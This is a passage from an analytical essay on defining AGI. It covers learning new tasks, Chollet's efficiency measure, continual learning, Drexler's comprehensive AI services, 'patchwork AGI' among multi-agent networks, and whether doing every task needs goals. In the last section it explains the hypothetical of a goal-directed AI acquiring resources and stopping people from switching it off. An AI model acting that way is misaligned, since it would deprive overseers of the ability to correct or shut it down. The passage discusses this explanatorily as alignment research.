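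Now suppose the AI also automates learning and setting up new procedures. It reads the law, lists the facts the return requires, and finds most of them in the door-entry records and the desk-booking system. The law doesn't say whether a desk counts as unused while its owner is at a building site. This matters a great deal to a firm of engineers, so the AI writes to the tax office. It drafts a procedure, tries it on last year's records, and counts 41 unused desks, although the office has only 38 desks. It finds that it counted the shared desks twice, corrects the procedure and files the return. It also keeps the procedure, so the next client's return takes a few minutes.

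A good accountant would have done much the same, including asking questions. The AI has also passed Kriuk's test, because it adapted without anyone at the supplier having to do anything.

The payroll program didn't have to change, because one part of the system wrote a new program that the supplier can now copy to every client. Drexler expects this to be the normal arrangement. He thinks pooling the experience of many copies and building upgrades centrally usually works better than having each copy modify itself. The system as a whole can therefore learn even if most of its programs never do.

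### Where the argument could fail

"Every human-manageable task" could mean the tasks people were able to do on 1 January 2026. The desk return isn't one of them, but "work out how to file a new kind of return" is, since accountants were already doing it. A system that stored a solution for each new return that had ever come up would automate only the past cases of this task. A phrasebook doesn't automate translation, because translators have to deal with sentences that aren't in the book. Automating learning likewise requires dealing with tasks that nobody prepared for.

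It matters how unfamiliar the new tasks are. Chollet distinguishes several degrees of generalisation. A program that recognises cats in new photographs handles new cases of a known task. A car that could drive anywhere would handle situations its makers hadn't foreseen, but within one field. People go further and take on entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything they have met before. An AI could be excellent at new tax returns and still be unable to start deciphering an unknown script. So a defender can't establish the second premise with tax returns and then rely on it for scripts, because the premise requires a system that can learn as widely as people do.

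The system also has to remember what it learns. No one in 1800 could have learned to design a microchip, however hard they studied. People got there in many steps, each manageable only for those who already knew the earlier ones. A system that worked out every new task perfectly but then forgot how would never get past the first step. "Setting up a way of doing it" therefore has to include keeping what the system has learned and building on it.

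**Noticing that there is a new task.** Clients don't ask for a tax return they have never heard of. Kriuk requires adaptive systems to recognise by themselves that their circumstances have changed, which he calls "regime detection". Changes that leave the form the same are the hardest to catch. If a court ruled that a desk counts as unused when its owner leaves before lunch, the AI might keep filing returns that looked as good as last year's but were wrong. Firms employ people to read court rulings for this reason, though, so catching such changes is also a task humans can do. If the AI acts only on request, the client can ask it once to watch for anything in tax law that affects the firm. A request to report anything else the client should know is harder, but people often make it of their lawyers.

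Working out how to do a task isn't always purely intellectual, because it can require physical experiments. The supplier could answer the question about timber joints only because somebody had burned some. An AI without a body can't do this, but it could choose the joints, have a laboratory burn them and interpret the results. This is enough for equivalence of coverage, which concerns only intellectual tasks. The need for experiments matters more for equivalence of role, because the AI can't learn about fire any faster than the laboratory can burn things.

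In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai, who also writes about AI safety, asks how anyone would build a service that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be. There are few past cases to train it on, and they may be poor guides to new technologies in new social conditions. Shah admits that he can't really explain how. Wei Dai suspects that it would take a general-purpose reasoner, which could then replace many of the narrower services. This is a good objection to the idea that narrow services will be enough, but it supports the task definition. People make such predictions with some success, so a system that automates every task humans can manage has to make them too. If Wei Dai is right, any system that meets the definition must contain a general-purpose reasoner.

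A system might be able to learn every task that people can learn but need a thousand times as many examples, which is a problem when data is scarce. We might hesitate to say that such a system has the breadth of human intelligence.

### How much experience learning takes

Chollet builds his definition of intelligence around this problem. He defines the intelligence of a system as its efficiency at acquiring skills over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how much it had to generalise. For a single task, we can simplify his formula to:

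intelligence ≈ generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

All three terms are measured relative to the information in the shortest program that does the task well enough. *Priors* are the share of that information the system had before training. *Experience* is the relevant new information it receives in training. *Generalisation difficulty* is the share that would still be missing given both the untrained system and the shortest program that gets all the training examples right. Chollet's full formula also multiplies by the skill reached and the value we place on the task, allows for different courses of training, and averages over all the tasks in the range.

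Suppose two AIs learn to file the desk return from worked examples. Each starts with 30 percent of the information it needs, and each example offers another 3 percent. The fast learner is ready after 10 examples. The slow learner needs 100 because it takes in so little from each one that the same information is still new to it the next time. Both have to supply the remaining 40 percent, which the examples leave out, by generalising. A third AI doesn't learn at all, because its makers wrote the whole procedure into it.

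| AI | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.4 | 0.3 | 10 × 0.03 = 0.3 | 0.67 |
| Slow learner | 0.4 | 0.3 | 100 × 0.03 = 3.0 | 0.12 |
| Fixed program | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three end up filing equally good returns, but the fast learner scores over five times as high as the slow one. The fixed program scores zero because its makers had already dealt with everything it faced. The supplier's forty million programs would score zero on all their tasks.

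Chollet offers this as a measure to steer researchers towards flexible systems, not as the one true definition of intelligence. He mentions that one could also count computing power, time, energy or the risks a learner runs. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that our sprawling everyday notion of intelligence comes down to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is one sign of it.

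Whether a definition of AGI should require efficiency, or inefficiency only makes a system more expensive, depends on how many examples there are. If the slow learner can make up a hundred practice returns and learn from them overnight, the client has no reason to care. But in the first year of the desk tax there are no past returns to learn from, and the tax office may have published only three worked examples. An accountant could manage with three. If the slow learner can't, it misses the June deadline and so fails at a task that people can do.

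The task definition already requires some efficiency in learning, so it doesn't need a separate condition for it. If people can learn something from three examples, and only three exist, a system that automates every task people can do must also manage with three. If examples are plentiful, the system can use as many as it likes and still meet the definition, though it learns less efficiently. Someone who thinks AGI should learn from as few examples as a person does, even when more are readily available, has a stricter idea of AGI, which is closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence.

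How efficiently an AI system learns also depends on whether we count its original training. Kriuk counts it when he writes that AI systems need several orders of magnitude more experience than people do on most tasks, as does Joscha Bach, who similarly complained that models consume the whole internet. Once trained, a model can learn quickly, as GPT-6 Astra did with the unfamiliar games, though AGI Society notes ARC Prize's warning that even a perfect score on them wouldn't prove AGI. Chollet would count any useful knowledge the model brought to the games among its priors. A client with a new tax return to file cares only about how much more experience the model needs.

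### The expert who can't form new memories

Drexler gives an example that seems to show that learning isn't necessary. In it, an expert in science or engineering can no longer form long-term memories because of a drug or a neurological defect. If she still solved problems brilliantly, we would recognise her intelligence. He concludes that competence doesn't depend on continued learning, even in people.

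He is right that we would call her intelligent. But she can take in an unfamiliar task, keep it in mind for an hour and work out how to do it, even though she can't retain the result. If she could only repeat solutions from before her illness, we would probably say that her memory had survived but much of her intelligence hadn't. So the example shows that an intelligent person may be unable to retain anything new, but not that she could be unable to deal with anything new.

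She also can't do every intellectual task people can. She could write a good report in an afternoon, but she couldn't learn Karakalpak over two years. If the report took a week, a notebook would help her with it, and a notebook might also help with some Karakalpak vocabulary. But it is hard to believe that anyone could become fluent if they had to look up every word again each morning.

### Learning on the job

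A language model's knowledge depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit in its network affects others. Developers adjust the weights in training and freeze them when they release the model. The model can pick up a new rule during a conversation and apply it, but the weights stay the same. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to the film *Memento*, whose hero can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body instead.

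"Continual learning" means continuing to learn from experience without losing what one already knows. The main obstacle is "catastrophic forgetting". A neural network spreads its knowledge across all its weights, so training it on something new can overwrite what it learned before. Researchers noticed this more than 35 years ago in tiny networks, and it still happens in large ones. Developers can reduce it by mixing old material in with the new. They can also leave the main weights alone and train a small set of extra ones, which Transformer likens to putting sticky notes in a cookbook. This second method works for small changes, but it can't teach the network a completely different subject.

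The usual workaround is to let the model look things up. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* distinguishes this from learning that changes the model's weights. If a model retrieves something harmful from a document, we can delete the document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. The difference matters for safety, but the task definition doesn't require a system to store what it learns in any particular place.

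There is some evidence that a model can learn new tasks partly by keeping notes. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave frozen models an external memory that turns each completed episode into plain-language rules the model can look up later. They tested Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, with feedback that either gave a correction or only reported success or failure. Models with the memory started level with those without it, but their success rates rose as the memory filled, while the others' stayed flat. The researchers work for The Memory Company and so have an interest in the result, but it is roughly what one would expect if a capable person with amnesia started keeping good notes.

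Notes may not be enough for the larger skills. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, a LessWrong post, considers a frozen model that has to imitate a learner whose weights change over millions of steps. The frozen model would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes using only its temporary activity, which the post calls impossible. A commenter suggests letting a model work something out during use, then training another model on the results so that the new one knows it from the start. The post may well be right about a single frozen model, but the task definition allows a system to include the machinery that trains its models, so such a system could use the commenter's method.

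People in AI disagree about how serious a problem the lack of continual learning is. Transformer reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called it a "huge huge problem" in June 2025, and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said there was some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thought that simply scaling up existing systems would lead to something indistinguishable from human continual learning.

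Patel returned to the subject in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies pay for training environments that teach models one skill after another, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argues that this is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, AGI isn't imminent, since human workers don't need to rehearse every piece of software they might use.

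This is the objection about the forty million programs, applied to how companies train their models. The dilemma leaves out two possibilities. First, practice on a thousand pieces of software might teach a model how to approach the next one, as it does with people. Second, AI could take over building the training environments. Each new skill would then still need its own training, but no human would have to provide it, so the system would be learning by Drexler's standard.

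*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of the field, supports Patel's view of what AGI requires. It argues that a general intelligence has to work in a world where tasks keep changing, so reaching AGI requires agents that keep improving after release, and stronger static models won't be enough. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed want such agents for a similar reason. On a podcast described in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's knowledge will always need updating. Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". *Are we in a continual learning overhang?*, another LessWrong post, also argues that AGI may come sooner than expected if recent methods for learning in the weights can be scaled up.

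Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, was less impressed by one of these methods, Google's Nested Learning, in which some layers of a network change quickly to take in new information while others change slowly to protect the old. He told Transformer that this probably just makes the model forget a little less. To learn as people do, he said, a system would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, figure out what problem it was trying to solve, and add what it learned without overwriting what it already knew. Existing methods still relied on humans to supply neatly packaged data.

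Human engineers do all of this for today's models. A system that automates every task humans can manage would do it in their place, so the new-task argument doesn't depend on anyone solving continual learning inside a single network. But Liu's list shows how much the argument's first premise requires. A company could automate all its accounting, legal work and programming and still be far from meeting it.

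### Tasks that bring all the others with them

In the new-task argument, learning new tasks is special because a system that can learn any task people can learn will eventually be able to do the others. Similarly, computer scientists informally call a problem "AI-complete" if solving it takes a full general intelligence. Fanya Montalvo coined the term in the 1980s by analogy with "NP-complete", which describes certain problems where a fast method for solving one would give us a fast method for a large class of others. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has proposed a stricter definition, which requires that people can solve the problem and that there is an efficient way to turn every other AI problem into it.

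Learning meets the second condition almost trivially, because we can turn any task into "learn to do this, and then do it". Other candidates, such as machine translation, are weaker. Researchers used to think translation was AI-complete, but language models now translate well and people still argue about whether they are AGI. Shah says that even superhuman translation would be a bounded service, although it would require detailed knowledge of engineering, history and science. For example, someone who can translate a paper on bridge design perfectly may still be unable to design a bridge.

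Blaise Agüera y Arcas's candidate is language as a whole, which he calls "AGI-complete". As Musser explains the reasoning, language models learn by predicting the next word in a text, which they can't do well without acquiring a lot of knowledge about the world. In people, language is a separate faculty, and some people with brain damage who can't speak or understand words can still do maths, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas says language models have no such clean separation, and they can also use other programs where they are weak. In 2023, he and Peter Norvig argued that AGI was already here, because the models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do.

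It isn't clear what mastering language includes. If it means being able to carry out any request that someone can put into words, then it includes every other task, but only because people can request every task in words. "File our tax return" is an English sentence, and a system that always carries out such requests well already meets the task definition. If mastering language means understanding and writing fluent prose, the claim that it brings every other task with it is much more interesting, and partly true, since a surprising range of other abilities did come with fluency. But the models of early 2026 wrote fluently about almost anything and still failed nearly every one of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3.

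## Whether a collection of separate systems counts as one general intelligence

The AI that filed the desk tax return had one part that read the law and wrote a procedure, and other parts that handled payroll and property tax. We called these parts together "the system". But suppose they came from different companies, worked in different ways and shared only a login page. Someone could grant that together they automate every intellectual task humans can do, and still say that they are many narrow intelligences rather than one general intelligence.

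One version of this objection succeeds. Suppose the engineering consultancy gets four thousand separate programs, and an employee has to work out which ones a tender needs, run them in the right order and copy the results from one into the next. A person has to do this skilled work for every tender, so the programs don't automate writing tenders. Adding up the achievements of unconnected AI systems is a similar mistake. If one company's model can design a bridge and another's can argue with planning authorities, it doesn't follow that any AI can get a bridge through a public inquiry. A collection of systems therefore meets the task definition only if AI also chooses and connects them.

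### How a request finds its service

Drexler's model of comprehensive AI services (CAIS) describes such a collection. He starts from the fact that organisations can do things far beyond any individual because they divide knowledge and labour. A chemist, an accountant and a mechanical engineer can train at the same time because their subjects overlap little, and a company would gain little by merging their daily work. He expects the same of AI, with any broadly capable system coordinating narrower parts.

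Parts of a system can specialise even when nobody plans it. Drexler's example is a translation system from 2017 that contained thousands of small networks, called "experts", and a manager that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. The experts all had the same design and no assigned specialities, but during training they came to specialise in peculiar details of grammar and meaning.

Drexler suggests connecting whole services by placing tasks and services in a single space. Neural networks often represent a picture or a sentence as an "embedding", a list of numbers that works like coordinates, so that similar things get similar coordinates. If developers trained the embeddings of tasks and services together, each service would end up near the tasks it does well. The system would give a new request coordinates that reflect its subject, the kind of answer the client wants and any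 limits on time or computing power, then send it to the nearest service.

A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity. If we scale each list of numbers to length 1, we get the similarity of two lists by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Identical lists score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. Real embeddings have tens to thousands of numbers, which rarely mean anything so tidy, but suppose we had just three, for how much a task concerns tax, property and attendance:

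| | Tax | Property | Attendance | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request: file the desk tax return | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Property tax service | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Office layout service | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Payroll tax service | 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

The property tax service is the nearest, but it would fill in the wrong form. Some service is always the nearest, so the system also has to detect when even that one is too far from the task. Drexler thinks good embeddings would help, because the distance between a task and a service would predict how well the service would do. If ordinary property tax returns usually scored above 0.95, a score of 0.86 would suggest that the service might not suit the task.

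Drexler pictures each service as a tile that covers the tasks it can do, with larger tiles for broader services and gaps for tasks that no service can do yet. Behind the tiles is a layer of slower services that train new ones on demand. The first client to ask for something new has to wait while the system collects data and trains on it, but later clients don't. Behind that layer are even slower and more resource-intensive services that do AI research when the usual training methods fail. Each request passes back through the layers until one can handle it, so the collection can cover every task even if each service is narrow.

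Finding the nearest service is easy. Drexler mentions an algorithm that finds a hundred near neighbours among over ten million embeddings in milliseconds, which Alibaba used to recommend products. A tender is harder to handle than a product search because someone has to divide it into pieces before looking for a service for each one. Drexler gives this job to higher-level services that delegate to narrower ones, so the result depends heavily on how well the higher-level services divide the work.

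Drexler concludes that broad, extensible and integrated services would themselves be general artificial intelligence, since they could take on new work as varied as engineering design, scientific inquiry and long-term planning. His model, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), differs from the usual picture of AGI mainly in that it is more concrete, uses different terms and doesn't assume that a general intelligence must be a single agent. The conclusion depends on the services being integrated, so it doesn't cover four thousand separate systems that each need their own login.

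### Patchwork AGI

Drexler describes something that developers could build on purpose. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that it could also come about without anyone planning it. They define AGI as a system that can do any task humans can routinely do. They hypothesize that a network of AI agents, programs that use tools and carry out work in several steps, may reach this level before any single agent does. They call the result "patchwork AGI".

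Their example is a financial report. Agent A receives the request and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and agent A turns the results into a summary. None of the four could have produced the report alone.

This may be only because each agent lacks some of the tools. If A could search, read filings and run code, it might be able to write the whole report. Tomašev and colleagues count access to tools as one source of specialisation. Another is the software that developers build around a model, which often makes an agent better in one field and worse in others. So the example shows that a group can do a task that none of its members has the tools to do alone, but it doesn't show that four agents can solve a problem too difficult for any of them.

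They expect specialists to multiply for economic reasons. The best model is too expensive for most tasks, so firms buy a cheaper one that is good enough, and developers put more effort into software that routes each task to the right agent. Shared communication standards let agents find each other. General ability might then build up gradually, or appear suddenly when someone introduces a better coordinator. The system might also have no coordinator, since agents could request help from each other or buy each other's skills.

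Puelma Touzel (2026), in *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine*, models mathematically how agents could divide roles without a coordinator. Agents meet in pairs, like drivers at a narrow bridge, and each either goes or defers. If both go, each loses 1. If both defer, each gets 3. If only one goes, that agent gets 6 and the other gets 2, an average of 4. Agents who choose at random with even odds average only 2.5, so settling who goes would gain them an average of 1.5 each per meeting.

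The agents in the model can sort themselves into roles by reading each other's reputations, which reflect what each has done before. Roles sustain themselves once the product of four quantities exceeds one: how long reputations last, how much evidence an agent can weigh, how clearly it can read the signals, and how strong the shared conventions are. Depending on the conventions, roles can appear one after another, or many can appear at once without warning. This makes the sudden version of patchwork AGI a little more plausible. But the agents only choose between two moves, so the model doesn't show whether a group that has sorted itself into roles could write a financial report.

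People may also be part of the patchwork. Tomašev and colleagues say that a collection which sets its own objectives and coordinates the work would still be patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense" if it hired people only for narrow specialist tasks or physical ones. The task definition is stricter because it lets the AI hire people for physical tasks but not for intellectual ones. The AI may hire a laboratory to burn timber joints, but if it has to hire a tax lawyer to interpret a clause, it hasn't automated that task. Tomašev and colleagues also describe a mature economy of agents in which the main human role is "orchestration and verification". That economy would fall short of AGI by the task definition, since deciding who does what and checking the results are intellectual tasks.

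The arrival of patchwork AGI could be hard to detect, since no company would launch it and no one could test it as a single product. Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for networks that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. They would track the hardest tasks that the best groups complete and how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities. They would also watch for stable clusters of agents that communicate heavily.

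A search for tasks that no member can do alone could miss some collections that meet the task definition. Ana, Ben and Cem could do seven tasks between them, but only task g was beyond each of them alone. If a coordinator sent a and b to Ana, d and e to Ben, and c and f to Cem, the three would cover six tasks, twice as many as any one of them could, without doing anything that a member couldn't do alone. On the "someone can" reading, the task definition requires only this kind of coverage.

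### Whether narrow parts can do whole jobs

Richard Ngo, who later proposed t-AGI, discussed Drexler's model with him several times and remained sceptical. Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, agrees that AI services may replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. But he argues that the weaker the individual services are, the harder it is to combine them into something that can compete with a unified agent.

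Many jobs don't divide neatly among separate systems. While Ngo was writing his comments on Drexler's ideas, he had to keep an overall impression of them in mind, which he revised as he went and which drew on much of what he knew. If one service understood the ideas and another wrote the comments, it is unclear what the first should pass on. A summary would probably leave out something the second service needed later.

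Ngo also points out that people use mostly the same faculties across different tasks. If many services need the same faculties, it would be more efficient to build one system that has them and can learn new tasks quickly. Combining services to do an unfamiliar job seems to require a broad understanding of the world, so whatever oversees the services would need that understanding.

Ngo objects to modular systems only when people specify what each module does and how it communicates with the others, because systems that learn these things usually do better. Later experience supports him, but it also makes collections of separate systems look more promising. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, had expected that people would need to design teams of AI agents as carefully as they design companies. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) admits that he was wrong and that organising work is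 "just one more thing AI can learn to do".

His point about shared faculties is about efficiency, so it counts against equivalence of role but not equivalence of coverage. Any collection that does every job would have to contain an overseer with that broad understanding, so the point about the overseer helps the task definition, as Wei Dai's point about predicting the effects of technology did.

Compounding errors are a problem here too. Suppose a tender takes 20 steps, a different service does each one, and a single uncorrected error ruins the tender. If the errors are independent, its chances are:

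| What happens | Chance that the tender is right |
|---|---|
| Each step succeeds 95% of the time | 36% |
| Each step succeeds 99% of the time | 82% |
| Each step and each of the 19 handovers succeeds 99% of the time | 68% |
| Each step succeeds 95% of the time, and a checker catches four errors in five and has the service try once more | 79% |

Each step would have to succeed about 99.7 percent of the time for the whole tender to be right 95 percent of the time without checking. A single system that takes 20 steps has the same problem, but it may avoid the handovers, which lower the collection's chance of success by 14 percentage points in this example. Checking helps a lot, and a collection can include services that only check. But if the checker is a copy of the service it checks, it will tend to make the same mistakes, and the last figure will be too optimistic.

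The tasks humans can do include single steps, whole tenders and projects that keep a team busy for a year. A collection that does all 20 steps of a tender fairly well but gets only 36 percent of its tenders right hasn't automated writing tenders, so it doesn't show that a collection could meet the task definition and still fail at most jobs. Anyone who defends the definition this way can't also claim that AI's ability to do each step of every job means AGI has arrived.

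### What a single system would add

Suppose two suppliers automate every intellectual task humans can do, at the same price and with the same speed and reliability. One uses a single enormous neural network and the other uses a million programs. It isn't obvious what the first supplier's clients would get that the second's wouldn't.

Separate systems might lack a shared memory. If a client mentions on Monday that fire engines will have to cross the car park, the structural calculations on Thursday must allow for their weight. A single system might remember this. In a collection, the program that spoke to the client has to record the fact where the structural program will read it. Human offices have the same problem and try to solve it with files and meetings, but they don't always succeed.

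*SwarmWorld* (Downes, 2026) describes an August 2026 experiment in which Subhadeep Pal, Fiona Wang and Markus Buehler compared AI agents that interacted in a shared world with agents that worked alone. The shared world served as an external memory, since agents could build on what others had left there. Interaction helped most when the agents had to build and maintain a range of technologies, and less when they had to find a single record-breaking object. Some agents became explorers, builders or maintainers without being assigned those roles. So we shouldn't expect a group to beat separate agents at everything, but the group's advantage lay in the kind of work that firms and laboratories do, where people keep adding to what their colleagues have made.

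Separate services might also fail to transfer ideas between fields. Economists, for example, discovered that they could turn an equation for pricing stock options into the one physicists use for heat flow. Noticing this takes knowledge of both subjects, so two specialists who never spoke to each other would miss it. Drexler's services do allow some transfer, because a service trained for one purpose can help with another, and one that nearly fits a new task is a good starting point for training. But this only reuses existing skills. If no part of the collection knew about both subjects, it could not notice that they share a structure, and so it would fail at a task that humans can do.

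A third difference concerns responsibility. If a footbridge collapses, the client wants to know who is to blame, but each of a million programs may have done its own part correctly. The supplier can still pay for the damage, however many programs it runs. Finding out what went wrong is an intellectual task, so the collection would have to do it as well as human investigators do. A single network might be no easier to investigate. Drexler argues that one opaque system built to do a complex job will need much the same division of labour inside, where we won't be able to see it.

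In all three cases, unity is useful because it helps get work done. If the second supplier's programs do the work equally well, they must have some other way to remember, transfer ideas and trace mistakes. One can still insist that general intelligence has to belong to a single mind, but that would require equivalent organisation as well as equivalent abilities.

### Firms, universities and brains

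We already credit groups with doing things that no member could do alone. An aircraft manufacturer builds an airliner, and a university teaches medicine, Sanskrit and particle physics. Tomašev and colleagues compare patchwork AGI to a research institution that solves problems too broad for any one scholar. They also cite the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue that a group can have beliefs and aims that differ from those of its members.

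The comparison is of limited help because the members of a university are people, who already have general intelligence. If the accounts department sends an engineer a figure that implies a footbridge will cost nine pounds, she notices the error because she knows roughly what bridges cost. A narrow program that formats budgets might format the figure without flagging it. The success of firms and universities shows that general intelligences can combine into something more capable, but not that narrow systems can combine into something general.

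Brains are a better example of that. No part of Ana's brain could write a tender alone, but we don't conclude that Ana lacks general intelligence. Ngo mentions the brain to warn against defining "service" too loosely, since each lobe would be a service if any useful computation counted as one. The example also supports the defender, because it shows that narrow parts can make up a general whole. However, the parts of a brain develop together and exchange signals constantly, while the supplier's programs might come from different companies and exchange documents.

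So neither example shows that anyone could build a general intelligence by connecting narrow programs that were made separately. But the task definition is only about what to call such a collection if it did every task. Its narrow parts would then no more disqualify it from being a general intelligence than Ana's narrow visual cortex disqualifies her.

### Who proved the Navier–Stokes result?

In September 2026, OpenAI used a group of AI agents to solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can, by developing a singularity in finite time. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026),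 10,000 autonomous agents found the proof, running on a model that the public couldn't use.

Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's figures in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. The agents reached their solution about 88 hours after the first one started. They sent 2.7 million messages about this problem and produced about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments in which language models write. That is about 48,000 tokens per message, which suggests that the agents worked for long stretches between messages. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

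Astra's release in the same month had led OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive to say that AGI had arrived. AGI Society treated the proof as relevant evidence of what OpenAI's systems could do, but pointed out that the more capable internal model had produced it. Evidence that Astra is AGI has to come from what Astra itself can do, so the proof doesn't support that claim. It does count as evidence that OpenAI's systems together are AGI, provided that they can pass work to each other without people doing part of it.

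The 10,000 agents are not a good example of patchwork AGI. They ran on one model, which OpenAI was also testing on other major problems, so they were more like 10,000 copies of one capable mathematician than a team of narrow specialists. For the task definition, how much people contributed matters far more than whether we call the agents one system or ten thousand. OpenAI's mathematicians chose the problems and directed the agents, and choosing a good problem is one of the harder intellectual tasks in mathematics.

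Other people's work may also have played a part. Willison reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent almost a year on related problems, with extensive help from AI models, including OpenAI's. OpenAI began its own attempt after hearing rumours of a breakthrough. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication and that the proofs differ significantly. It also says it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but it thinks this unlikely. General mathematical training wouldn't count against the AI, any more than a surgeon's training counts against her. But if the data had included the key ideas for this problem, some of the credit would belong to the people who came up with them.

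Hansen (2026) argues in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that Astra's Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written proof it was given. He also proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), which no computer can solve in every case. That result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't show whether a particular translation is faithful. His case against this one rests on comparing the two proofs. If he is right, the computer's check doesn't confirm the written argument, even though the Lean proof is valid. Astra would then have done more than translate, because it would have supplied some of the argument that the computer accepted.

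## Whether doing every task requires an AI with goals of its own

OpenAI's mathematicians chose the Navier–Stokes problem and gave it to the 10,000 agents. A human mathematician might have spent years on it because she wanted to know the answer or become famous. Some people would say that an AI without such goals lacks part of what makes us generally intelligent, however many problems it solves for others.

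Whether an AI has goals of its own also matters for alignment, the problem of getting AI to act as its makers intend. Most of the classic arguments that AGI could be catastrophic are about a *goal-directed agent*, a system that chooses actions over time to bring about outcomes it aims at. If an AI aims to fill the world with as many footbridges as possible, it has a reason to acquire money and steel, and to stop anyone from switching it off, since it can't build footbridges while it is off. Almost any other open-ended aim would give it similar reasons. An AI that designs one footbridge when a client asks and then stops has no such reasons, even if its designs are just as good. Two systems could therefore automate the same tasks and differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

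### Maximising expected utility

The textbook goal-directed agent is an *expected utility maximiser*. It gives every possible outcome a number, called its utility, and chooses the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. For example, suppose it can bid for one of two tenders. Winning the large one has a utility of 100, winning the small one 30, and losing 0. If it has a 30 percent chance of winning the large tender and an 80 percent chance of winning the small one, it bids for the large one, because 0.3 × 100 = 30 is more than 0.8 × 30 = 24.

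Drexler denies that a very intelligent AI must be a powerful agent with far-reaching goals, or that a large collection of intelligent AIs must amount to one such agent. People might draw these conclusions from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's proof that anyone whose choices meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if they were maximising expected utility.

Drexler points out that the conditions are easy to meet. A system that never acts meets them, as does one that values all outcomes equally. A system that acts only once has no opportunity to be inconsistent. Even a superhuman translation program needs no goal beyond translating the next sentence. He also appeals to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. People often cite the thesis as a warning that a brilliant AI might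 have terrible goals, but it also implies that one might have a very small goal, such as finishing one set of drawings by Friday.

As for collections, Drexler notes that a group of rational agents needn't maximise any utility function at all. An old puzzle about voting shows how this can happen. Three services rank designs for a footbridge, and the supplier goes by majority vote:

| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
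|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | timber | steel | stone |
| Durability | steel | stone | timber |
| Looks | stone | timber | steel |

Two of the three services prefer timber to steel, two prefer steel to stone, and two prefer stone to timber. Each service's own preferences are consistent, but no set of utilities fits the majority preferences, because timber would need a higher utility than steel, steel than stone, and stone than timber.

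Drexler regards disagreement between services as an advantage. A client can ask one service to design a bridge and a competing service to criticise the design, which she couldn't do if they were a single agent. But someone still has to choose a design, and if they leave that choice to a coordinating service with a settled view of what makes a bridge good, the collection might start to behave like one agent. Drexler has shown that a collection of services need not have a single aim, but not that it won't have one, and he says that agent-like behaviour could emerge without anyone intending it.

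Drexler also sees little practical reason to build a single all-purpose agent. People want AI to drive a car, design a spacecraft or care for a patient, and they care about how good, cheap and reliable the work is. A collection of AI services that can develop new ones could supply all of this. It could even improve AI technology, because AI research is another set of tasks. Drexler suspects that we expect AI to have goals because we know intelligence from animals. An organism must keep itself alive and act in the world to leave descendants, but software doesn't have to do either. He still expects people to build all-purpose agents out of curiosity and long-standing ambition, unless someone prevents it.

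### An argument in the comments

In the comments on Ngo's 2019 post about Drexler's model, Wei Dai, Ngo and Shah argued about whether the definition of AGI should include goals. Wei Dai thought "AGI" was a clearer term than Drexler's "service". He took an AGI to be an approximate expected utility maximiser, which is a fairly compact category. Services range from image classifiers to strategic planners, and he found the advanced ones hard to tell apart from AGI.

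Ngo replied that AGIs might have this trait but that we shouldn't define them by it. He thought Drexler would expect the first system able to do everything we want from an AGI not to resemble a maximiser, and he considered whether Drexler was right an open empirical question. This seems correct, because if "AGI" simply meant a maximiser, Drexler's prediction would be false by definition. Maximising also isn't enough for general intelligence, since a narrow chess program can maximise its chance of winning. Wei Dai later admitted that he had oversimplified, partly because his description would include AIs without general intelligence.

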